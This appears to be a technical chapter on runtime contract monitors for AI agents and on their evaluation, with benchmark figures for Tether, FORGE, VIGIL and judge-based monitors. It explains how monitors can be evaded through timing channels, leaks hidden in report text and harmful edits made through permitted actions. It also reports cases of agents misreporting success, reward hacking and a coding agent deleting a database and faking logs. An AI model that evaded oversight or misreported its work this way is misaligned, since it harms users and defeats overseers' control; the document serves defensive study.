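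The monitor's log does not include the other 300 requests, so the firm needs an independent record. If the client's servers logged 4,300 requests from the agent's machine, someone has to explain the difference between the two logs. The client's logs would not contain requests to a third party's server, so the firm should also count connections at its own firewall. Until someone finds the cause, the firm can't rely on the budget or the scope and should stop the test.

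A mapping error can leave the totals equal. If the interception software records a POST request as a GET, both logs contain one request but list different methods. The firm therefore has to compare fields as well as totals. When the software can't determine a field, it should leave the field empty so that the contract can deny the event. The web-test contract already denies events with an empty method, because an empty method is neither GET nor HEAD.

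A monitor can also report an event correctly but in too little detail. Tether can detect that a program has connected to a PostgreSQL database, but it doesn't model the queries. The default labels in Sistla and colleagues' policy treat the whole database server as one resource, so reading a public price list and reading the customer table look the same. The database's own log might show the difference, but only after the query has run.

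### Two executions with the same events

Suppose the firm has extended the web-test contract so that the agent can upload vulnerability reports to the dashboard. The agent finds a flaw that exposes customer records, and writes it up. In execution A, the report describes the flaw. In execution B, the agent also pastes in ten customer records as evidence, which the client has forbidden. The two executions are otherwise identical, and the upload tool labels both messages as vulnerability reports:

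| | Execution A | Execution B |
|---|---|---|
| Destination and port | dashboard, 443 | dashboard, 443 |
| Protocol and method | TCP, POST | TCP, POST |
| Size | 2,048 bytes | 2,048 bytes |
| Time and agent | the same | the same |
| Declared flow | vulnerability report to dashboard | vulnerability report to dashboard |
| Text of the report (not in the event) | the flaw | the flaw and ten customer records |

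The event *e* and the realised trace so far, τ, are the same in A and B. A deterministic monitor's decision depends only on *e* and τ, so it must make the same decision in both. Allowing the upload lets customer records out in B, and denying it blocks a legitimate report in A. No such monitor can therefore be both sound and transparent for the rule "send no customer records".

Deciding at random doesn't help. A monitor that allows the upload with probability *p* does so with the same probability in both executions. It misses the violation in B with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate report in A with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 100%, as they would if the monitor ignored the event and tossed a coin.

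In the terms of the observation-boundary theorem, the rule is not observable, so more computing power or a better proof wouldn't help either. The difficulty is not undecidability, since anyone who read the two reports could tell them apart.

The events would differ if the upload tool scanned each report and declared "customer records to dashboard" for B. The disclosure clause would then deny the upload, but the guarantee would depend on the scanner. Without a scanner, the firm could discover the leak only by reading a stored copy of the message, and storing copies means keeping the customer records too.

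The disclosure guarantee is also weaker when the attacker controls the website under test. David and colleagues treat this as a separate threat model, in which the attacker can see the timing and content of the agent's requests. The monitor can still keep the agent within its scope and budget. But every permitted request to that website reveals something to the attacker, so the guarantee that findings go only to the dashboard covers much less.

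### Information in the timing of requests

The core contract has no clause about time, so an agent can vary the gaps between permitted requests to pass information to whoever receives them, without causing any inadmissible event. It can also use the order and sizes of the requests. Someone could search the log for unusual patterns, but these would be weak evidence, because an honest agent's timing is irregular too.

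David and colleagues mention two remedies: rules about timing patterns, and *timing normalisation*, which removes variation in timing. Their formal monitor can't normalise timing because it can only allow or block an event, not delay it. A separate component would have to hold the allowed requests and release them at fixed intervals.

At one request every six seconds, the web test's 10,000 requests would take 16 hours and 40 minutes. If the agent had no request ready, the empty slot would reveal something unless the component sent a dummy request, which would use up budget. This is probably worthwhile only when even a tiny leak would matter, as with an encryption key.

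### Harm done through permitted actions

Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that maliciously changes code in a file it is allowed to edit. If a developer asks an agent to repair a login page, the contract has to let it edit the page's code. A sound repair and one that introduces a security flaw can both produce a single write to the same file, so in both cases every premise of the proof holds and the trace complies with the contract.

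Recording the new code would not be enough to identify the harm, though a record might be enough for the customer records, because the harm depends on what the code does when it runs. Tests and code review may reveal the flaw. If they don't, the developer may learn of it only when someone exploits it.

In the web test, the agent could overload a fragile server by sending all its requests within a few minutes. This is an error in how the contract was written, and a rate limit would fix it. A careless agent could also fetch every page and overlook the flaws in them, which no limit on its actions would prevent.

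### Rules that compare runs

Suppose another client gives the agent a confidential list of servers that lack a security update, and forbids it to reveal the list. The agent sensibly tests those servers first. None of its requests contains anything from the list, but anyone who can see the order of the tests can guess which servers are vulnerable.

The client wants *non-interference*, which means that changing a secret must not change anything an outsider can observe. Let Out(*x*, *s*) be what an outsider observes in a run with public input *x* and secret *s*. The rule is

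Out(*x*, *s*) = Out(*x*, *s*′) for every *x* and every pair of secrets *s* and *s*′.

This form applies to a deterministic agent. A language model's choices are partly random, so for a real agent the two sides would be probability distributions.

No single trace can break this rule. Suppose there are two servers, one for the API and one for logins, and consider three simple agents that all read the list:

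- The API-first agent always tests the API server first.
- The login-first agent always tests the login server first.
- The list-first agent starts with whichever server the list names.

Only the list-first agent reveals the secret. But its trace is the same as the API-first agent's when the list names the API server, and the same as the login-first agent's when the list names the login server. A monitor that never blocks the two harmless agents must therefore allow everything the list-first agent does.

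In 2010, Clarkson and Schneider studied *hyperproperties*, which are rules about sets of traces. Sistla and colleagues cite that work to explain why Tether cannot guarantee non-interference exactly. Tether can instead enforce a stricter safety rule, such as "send nothing to an outside server after reading sensitive data". This rule stops the leak, but it also prevents an agent that has read the list from testing anything.

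The client could instead fix the order of the tests before the agent reads the list, but the agent could then no longer use the list to prioritise them. To find out whether an existing agent leaks this way, the client would have to run it many times in a test environment with different lists and compare its requests.

### How much work fell outside Tether's model

Sistla and colleagues used recorded agent runs from two benchmarks to estimate the size of the gap. MonitoringBenchHonest consists of system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena consists of software work in environments with several services. In the adversarial runs, the agent also had a harmful side task.

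They first left out runs that they could not replay faithfully, for example because they could not imitate a service that the run needed. They then selected the runs in which every action ran in the foreground and had a meaning that Tether modelled. This gave 417 runs from MonitoringBenchHonest and 1,517 from LinuxArena, which they used for their main results. They present the following figures as an analysis of the remaining replayable runs:

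| Runs outside the main test | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|
| Needed inspection of content | 28.2% | 22.1% |
| Tether could stop at the boundary but not analyse | 36.3% | 71.5% |

The denominator is therefore most likely the replayable runs left over after the main test, not all the runs in each benchmark. Sistla and colleagues don't give the size of that group or say how many of its runs were adversarial, so the figures can't be converted into numbers of runs and don't mean that 28.2% of attacks would get past Tether.

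The wording also leaves it unclear whether the second row is a share of all the leftover runs or only of those that didn't need content inspection. If it is a share of all the leftover runs, 35.5% of them on MonitoringBenchHonest and 6.4% on LinuxArena belong to neither row. If it is a share of only those that didn't need content inspection, Tether could stop about 26% of all the leftover runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and about 56% on LinuxArena.

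Despite these doubts, the figures show that actions outside Tether's model occurred in ordinary kinds of computer work. Such actions could be more or less common at a firm than in the benchmarks.

### What it costs to close the gaps

#### Extending the event model

The firm could add a field for the text of each report, and the monitor could then enforce exact rules about that text. The strictest rule would require a fixed form. Suppose a report may name only one of 50 types of flaw, one of 20 hosts and a severity from 1 to 5. That leaves 50 × 20 × 5 = 5,000 possible reports, so the text of one report can convey at most about 12 bits (log₂ 5,000). This is less than two characters of ordinary text, so customer records would not fit. But the agent couldn't explain how to reproduce the flaw either, so someone at the firm would have to work that out again.

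David and colleagues' theorems also apply to new event classes if the assumptions about mediation and observation still hold, so most of the work is in the software that must fill in the new fields correctly.

Sistla and colleagues suggest extending Tether to trace a whole container, so that it can follow background processes, and to translate database queries into dedicated abstract actions. Someone would have to define how each kind of query moves data between tables, then test the translation. Neither change would help with the runs that needed content inspection.

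#### Denying what the model doesn't cover

The boundary figures come from a stricter policy that prohibits background processes and database access. Tether can block a database connection once it detects that the agent is trying to use a database, without determining what the query does.

The ban protects the system but also blocks useful work, because it stops harmless queries along with harmful ones. LinuxArena's 71.5% suggests that it could block a lot of useful work for software that depends on databases or background services. Sistla and colleagues don't report how many harmless runs the ban would interrupt. Tether could ask the user instead of blocking the action, but a user who is asked dozens of times may start approving actions without reading the questions.

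Denial does not work for the coding agent that repairs a login page, because a ban on editing code would prevent the repair.

#### Adding a judge

David and colleagues allow for a second layer that can examine a message's content, estimate an action's purpose, or ask a person to approve the action. If this layer can only add denials, its mistakes can't let through anything the contract forbids, so the monitor stays sound. But the layer may block legitimate work, in which case the system is no longer transparent. David and colleagues report no measurements of how well such a layer performs.

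The judge has to read the report to tell executions A and B apart, which exposes the customer records to another model, perhaps on another company's servers. The judge's decisions can also be hard to reproduce. Sistla and colleagues found that Auto Mode, the judge built into the coding agent Claude Code, could give different verdicts on the same run.

They also suggest using a classifier to supply abstract actions that system calls don't reveal. Any guarantee would hold only if the classifier was correct. A firm should be especially careful about letting the classifier lift a restriction, for example by marking a file as safe to upload, because one mistake could permit something that the exact rules would have blocked.

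Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* for using several layers of protection together. They collected 52 publicly reported safety incidents and judged that layered protection could have fully prevented 40 of them and reduced the harm in 11 more. These are judgements about what would have happened, and the protection includes fallible output filters as well as exact permission checks, so the count doesn't show how many incidents a contract alone would have stopped.

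### Why compliance does not show that the task was done

The web-test contract contains only limits, so a test that stops after ten requests is as compliant as one that covers every host. An agent that stops early may still report that it has tested everything, and no clause checks whether a report is true.

Ng and colleagues audited 32 public cases in which an agent or model claimed success or presented its output as correct although it wasn't. One of the 32 is disputed. For the other 31, they required a dated public incident, a claim that the output was correct or complete, known facts that contradicted the claim, and two independent sources. They sorted the failures as follows:

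| Failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 13 |
| Broken result | 8 |
| Harmful side effect | 5 |
| Partly finished work | 4 |
| Reward hacking (meeting the measure of success without doing the task) | 2 |

In one case, a New York lawyer filed a court brief citing six precedents that ChatGPT had invented. A monitor that checked where ChatGPT could send data would not have caught this, but someone who looked up the citations would have. The audit shows that such failures take many forms, but it can't show how often they happen, because Ng and colleagues selected known failures and did not count the tasks that agents completed correctly.

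Their remedy is *evidence-gated submission*. The system running the agent accepts a task as complete only if the log contains specified evidence that a program can check without relying on the agent's own account. For a code repair, their example requires three things:

- The agent has saved a new version of the code.
- The developers' test suite passes on that version.
- The new version actually changes something.

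The evidence has to suit the task. Ng and colleagues concluded that, of the 32 cases, eight would have needed at least a citation lookup, eight a captured log, seven a test run, five human approval, three a check of some external state, and one a screenshot.

Such gates seem to be uncommon. Ng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems and found that 11 recorded tool output and nine recorded file changes. Only two documented a full gate on submission, and four more had a partial one. The two with full gates were GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which relies largely on the developers' own automated tests, and OSWorld, which is a benchmark rather than a deployed product. Vendors may have internal checks that they don't document.

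A gate at the end of a task can't undo damage already done. In one of the cases, a Replit coding agent deleted a database during a code freeze and then produced 4,000 fake users and false logs. Checking the database would have exposed the false report, but only a permission check before the deletion could have saved the data.

Passing the gate doesn't prove that the work is good either. Ng and colleagues cite *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, a study of a benchmark for programming agents. It found that 7.8% of the repairs that had looked successful failed when the researchers ran more of the developers' tests.

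For the web test, a program could check that the agent sent at least one request to every host and filed a report on each. This would catch a report about a host the agent never contacted, but not whether the agent examined the pages carelessly. To measure how thoroughly the agent examines pages, the client could plant ten known flaws in a copy of its site and count how many the agent reports. If the agent finds only six, the client shouldn't take a report of "no flaws found" as evidence that a host is secure.

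## Testing a monitor and reading the results

The soundness proof covers every sequence of events an agent could propose, so the security firm doesn't need to test whether its monitor applies the contract correctly. It still needs to test whether the events are accurate, how often the monitor interferes, and whether the agent can still do its job.

Event extraction is the most important part to test, because the proof assumes the events are correct. The firm could write a script that sends a known set of requests, say 50 GETs, 20 POSTs and five redirects, and run it through every route the agent might use (curl, a Python library, a browser). The firm would then compare the monitor's events with the log of a server it controls. A missing event or one with the wrong method is a fault, even if the monitor happened to make the right decision.

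To find needless denials, the firm could ask a human tester to do the job the client wants and count how many of her requests the monitor denies. If the monitor is transparent, each denial means that the contract is stricter than the client intended or that an event was wrong.

The last two tests need a live agent. One compares how many planted flaws the agent finds with and without the monitor. The other checks whether, after a denial, the agent stops, repeats the same request, finds a permitted way to do the job, or attempts a different violation.

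### Tether on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether, which infers a command's effects from its system calls, on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has 88 system-administration tasks and four harmful side tasks, and LinuxArena has more than 340 software tasks and 81 harmful side tasks. The researchers rebuilt each task's environment in a sandbox and replayed the recorded commands one at a time.

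For comparison, they gave the same runs to Claude Code's built-in judge, Auto Mode, running on Claude Sonnet 5. They tried it with its default rules and then with Tether's policy added word for word. *Recall* is the share of attacks that a monitor blocks, or one minus the miss rate.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (recall) | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
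| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Neither version of Auto Mode detected attacks hidden inside scripts, where the command line doesn't show what the script will do. Adding the policy removed about two thirds of the false alarms, but Auto Mode then missed eight more attacks because it sometimes allowed requests to hosts that weren't on the policy's list.

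The results differed greatly between the benchmarks, which the totals don't show. On MonitoringBenchHonest, Auto Mode with the policy missed 35 of 199 attacks and blocked 32 of 218 harmless runs, while Tether missed none and blocked five. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode missed two of 145 attacks and blocked 23 of 1,372 harmless runs, while Tether missed none and blocked 69. A firm whose work resembles LinuxArena would therefore get three times as many false alarms from Tether as from Auto Mode, but would catch two more of every 145 attacks.

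It is also debatable how many of Tether's 74 false alarms were mistakes. In 50 of them, the agent edited a protected file such as /etc/passwd although the task hadn't asked for this, for example while installing a package. In seven, it contacted a host that the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 denials correct because nobody had authorised the actions. The other 17 came from reads of secret or sensitive files. Counting only those 17 would reduce the false-block rate to 1.1%, but a user whose package failed to install would probably count all 74.

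### What the perfect score leaves out

Sistla and colleagues included only the 344 attacks that they could replay and in which Tether could model every action. They excluded, for example, attacks that can be detected only by inspecting content and attacks that the benchmark triggers only after the agent has finished. Tether's 100% block rate therefore applies only to the kinds of attack it was built to analyse.

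This selection also makes the comparison with Auto Mode less informative. A language model might catch some of the excluded attacks by reading the content of a message or a code change, but the table doesn't include those detections.

The false-block rate is also likely to be higher on new tasks, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on benchmark runs.

Even without these problems, 344 attacks could not show that the miss rate is zero. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.87% would still block 344 independent attacks in a row about 5% of the time (0.9913³⁴⁴ ≈ 0.05). These attacks were not independent, since all 199 on MonitoringBenchHonest came from the same four side tasks.

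Finally, a recording can't show how an agent would react after Tether denies a command. A live agent might look for another way to leak the file, or it might drop the attack and finish its legitimate task.

Sistla and colleagues partly addressed this with a live test in which they told Gemini 3.8 Flash to get past Tether in a small fake environment. The model had ten tasks and up to 15 rounds for each. This test and their random testing of file operations exposed faults in event extraction, which they repaired. The attacker's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether. A low rate on a fresh set of tasks would be stronger evidence, because repairs can be specific to the attacks that prompted them. A second model discarded any command outside Tether's scope, so this test has the same blind spot as the recorded runs.

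### Why most blocks would be false alarms

Attacks made up 18% of the runs in the main test, so 344 of Tether's 418 blocks, or 82%, were correct. Real attacks are much rarer. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is an attack and that Tether's error rates stay the same. In 100,000 runs:

- There are 100 attacks, and Tether blocks all of them.
- There are 99,900 harmless runs, and Tether blocks 4.7% of them, or about 4,650.

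Only 100 of the roughly 4,750 blocked runs are attacks, which is about 2%. In general, if *q* is the share of runs that are attacks, *r* the recall and *f* the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are attacks is

*qr* / (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

With the same *q*, 0.9% of Auto Mode's blocks are correct under its default rules, and 2.5% are correct when it has the policy. Auto Mode with the policy has a slightly higher share of correct blocks than Tether, but it lets about 11 of the 100 attacks through.

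Sistla and colleagues make the same general point, but the rate of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. At one attack per 100 runs, about 18% of Tether's blocks would be correct. At one attack per 1,000 runs, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the blocks to be correct.

A monitor can still be worth having if 98% of its blocks are false alarms, because a leaked customer database does far more harm than a needless denial, which may delay the work by a few minutes. But the firm shouldn't treat each block as a security incident or shut the agent down every time. Asking a person to review the blocks may not work well either, because she would see about 46 false alarms for each attack.

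### When the agent can react

Ray reran a live agent with a monitor in place. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter model working through 949 AgentDojo episodes in each condition. The monitor used a fallible judge, not a contract, and Ray tried judges of two sizes:

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 45 of 949 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 of 949 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
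| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 of 949 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The smaller judge cut successful attacks by 91%, but it also blocked most of what the agent tried to do. Blocking 78% of calls at random would also stop most attacks, leaving about 10 of the 45 if each attack needed a single call and the agent never retried. The judge was probably better than random, because random blocking without retries would have left at most 5.6% of tasks complete. Still, much of the 91% reduction may reflect how much the judge blocked. The larger judge interfered far less, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

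Ray also compared individual tasks with and without the monitor, using 389 pairs of runs. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the monitor, and five succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22, so the monitor changed 51 outcomes but reduced the total number of successful attacks by only seven.

A denial could cause an attack if it leads the agent to content it would not otherwise have read. In the web test, for example, the monitor stops the agent from following a redirect, so the agent looks for another route and opens a page that contains a hidden instruction.

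Ray concludes that the attacks that succeeded only with the monitor prove that blocking changes later behaviour. That follows if the agent would otherwise have behaved identically in both runs. If its choices were partly random, some of these attacks could have succeeded by chance. A firm can check this by running the unmonitored agent twice and counting how many outcomes differ.

With a sound contract monitor, the agent can't reach evil.com however it responds to a denial, but it may give up on the web test or do harm in ways the contract permits.

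### When denials help the agent finish

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that a monitor can improve an agent's work. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a second model playing the customer. A run succeeds if the database is correct at the end.

The airline's tools don't enforce its policy. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel any booking, even one that is non-refundable under the policy. In 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. Gpt-4o-mini is a small model from 2024.

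Reddy and colleagues added four short programs that check a tool call against the database before it changes anything:

- A cancellation must satisfy the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken.
- A baggage change must follow the rules on free bags and removals.
- The number of passengers on a booking must stay the same.
- The agent must have read a record before it changes it.

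If a call fails a check, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. With these checks, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs per condition. A repetition with 750 new runs per condition gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, as the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

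Most of the gain came from the tasks where a check rejected something. On those 26 tasks, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

#### Why the results differ from Ray's

In the airline test, a forbidden change usually leaves the database wrong, so the agent fails the task if the change goes through. Denying such a change loses nothing and lets the agent try again. Ray's smaller judge blocked so many calls that it must also have stopped many that the agent needed. A monitor's effect on task success therefore depends on how often its denials are right and on whether a violation would have made the task fail anyway.

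Reddy and colleagues counted a denial as correct if the reference solution also avoided the denied call. By this measure, all 161 denials by the cancellation check were correct, while 40 of the 42 by the baggage check were wrong. The cancellation check was also the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. Both checks are exact, repeatable programs, so a check can be exact and still enforce a badly written rule.

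The checks also help only where the tools don't already enforce the rules. In τ²-bench's retail domain, the tools already reject most forbidden calls. The success rate there was 62.5% without the added checks and 57.8% with them, over 64 runs per condition. The difference could be chance, although a mistake in one check probably contributed.

Some caution about the main result is warranted because Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks and tested them on the same 50 tasks, and they repeated the test with new random seeds, not new tasks. They didn't test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. Part of the improvement may come from the explanation the agent receives rather than the denial itself. Explanations don't always help, though. On one task, the same check kept blocking the agent, which failed all five times. The checks are also not a sound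 monitor, because if one crashes, the call goes ahead.

#### FORGE on the same benchmark

A stronger model still benefited. With the same four checks, GPT-5.2 went from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat this test. Palumbo and colleagues provide something close to a repetition. They translated the benchmark's policies into rules for FORGE, their Datalog monitor, and ran three models four times on every task:

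| Airline tasks | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Average | 74.7% | 81.5% |

The retail average rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%, which fits the explanation that retail tools already enforce their own rules. The airline gain was again concentrated where the monitor intervened. FORGE denied at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model, and success in those 33 rose by 31.1 percentage points.

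Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on a group of agents that look for links between drugs and side effects. An agent had to register before querying a US government database of drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, because an agent that received a denial could read the reason, register and try again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, and the average trial took 67 seconds with FORGE and 59 without it.

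### The same monitor with different rules

FORGE did reduce usefulness on AgentDojo. Palumbo and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent, with 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs, and repeated everything five times. In each condition below, the system also repeated the user's request after every batch of tool results, which is a simple defence in its own right:

| Added defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
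|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The tool filter has a language model choose in advance which tools the task needs. The information-flow rules forbid any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. The provenance rules are less strict and depend on whether the user requested the particular action and whether its target came from an acceptable source.

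The two sets of rules ran on the same monitor and stopped nearly the same share of attacks, but the agent completed almost twice as many tasks with the provenance rules. Much of the drop in completed tasks under enforcement therefore comes from the rules. A firm could also reasonably choose the tool filter, which lets through more attacks but leaves the agent more useful.

AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempts the attacker's tool calls, even if FORGE blocks them. When Palumbo and colleagues counted these blocked attacks as failures, the attack success rate under the provenance rules fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. The remaining successful attacks were in the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this test.

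Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. With no defence, attackers succeeded in 4.7% of runs against Ray's small agent, 25.2% against GPT-4o here, and 47.0% against GPT-4.1 in the Kairos tests. The setups differed, and a weak agent may also fail at the attacker's task. The 0.4% rate with Ray's smaller judge therefore doesn't show that the judge protects better than FORGE.

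### VIGIL on rules about order

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule in a skill's documentation, often one about the order of steps.

| Monitor | Violations caught (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Progent and AgentSpec are earlier systems that decide on one call at a time. Even with access to the whole run, the language-model judge missed a third of the violations, though it raised fewer false alarms than VIGIL. VIGIL's false-block rate was 10.0%, although the paper's abstract gives it as "below 10%".

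VIGIL's advantage over the judge depends on the kind of rule. On AgentDojo, where one call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL caught 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and the judge caught 297 with 34.

VIGIL's misses again show the limits of event extraction. In one run, a script created an archive and deleted the original file without the integrity check the rule required in between. VIGIL received no events for the separate steps because they all happened inside one script. Its false alarms came from mistakes in translating the documentation into rules.

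In this test, 69 of VIGIL's 77 alerts (90%) were correct. But nearly half the runs contained a violation, because Li and colleagues had picked runs where an enforceable rule seemed relevant. On the real skill bundles, 34 of 44 alerts (77%) were confirmed as violations.

Both tests used recordings, and the one with real skill bundles replaced outside programs with stand-ins that only logged each call. The tests therefore measure detection, but not whether an agent recovers after VIGIL blocks it.

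### What a report on a monitor should contain

Ray proposes a minimum standard for reporting such tests. The checklist below builds on it and adds excluded cases, with the web test as an example:

| Item | What to state | In the web test |
|---|---|---|
| Rule language | What the rules can express and how much of the past they can use | The eight-part contract, in which only budgets depend on earlier requests |
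| Trusted inputs | Every fact the monitor accepts without checking, and where it comes from | Methods and hosts from the proxy, addresses from the compiled scope, labels from the upload tool |
| Operating point | Misses and false blocks at the settings in actual use, as counts; for a judge, also the threshold, the calibration examples and the assumed limits on an attacker | How many forbidden test requests got through, and how many compliant runs the monitor interrupted |
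| Excluded cases | How many runs the testers left out, why, and how many of them were attacks; also which runs they used to tune the rules | Runs with background processes, and leaks hidden in the text of a report |
| Denials | Whether the agent sees a denial and its reason, and how live runs with and without the monitor compare | The agent sees "out of scope" and continues; the number of planted flaws it finds in each condition |
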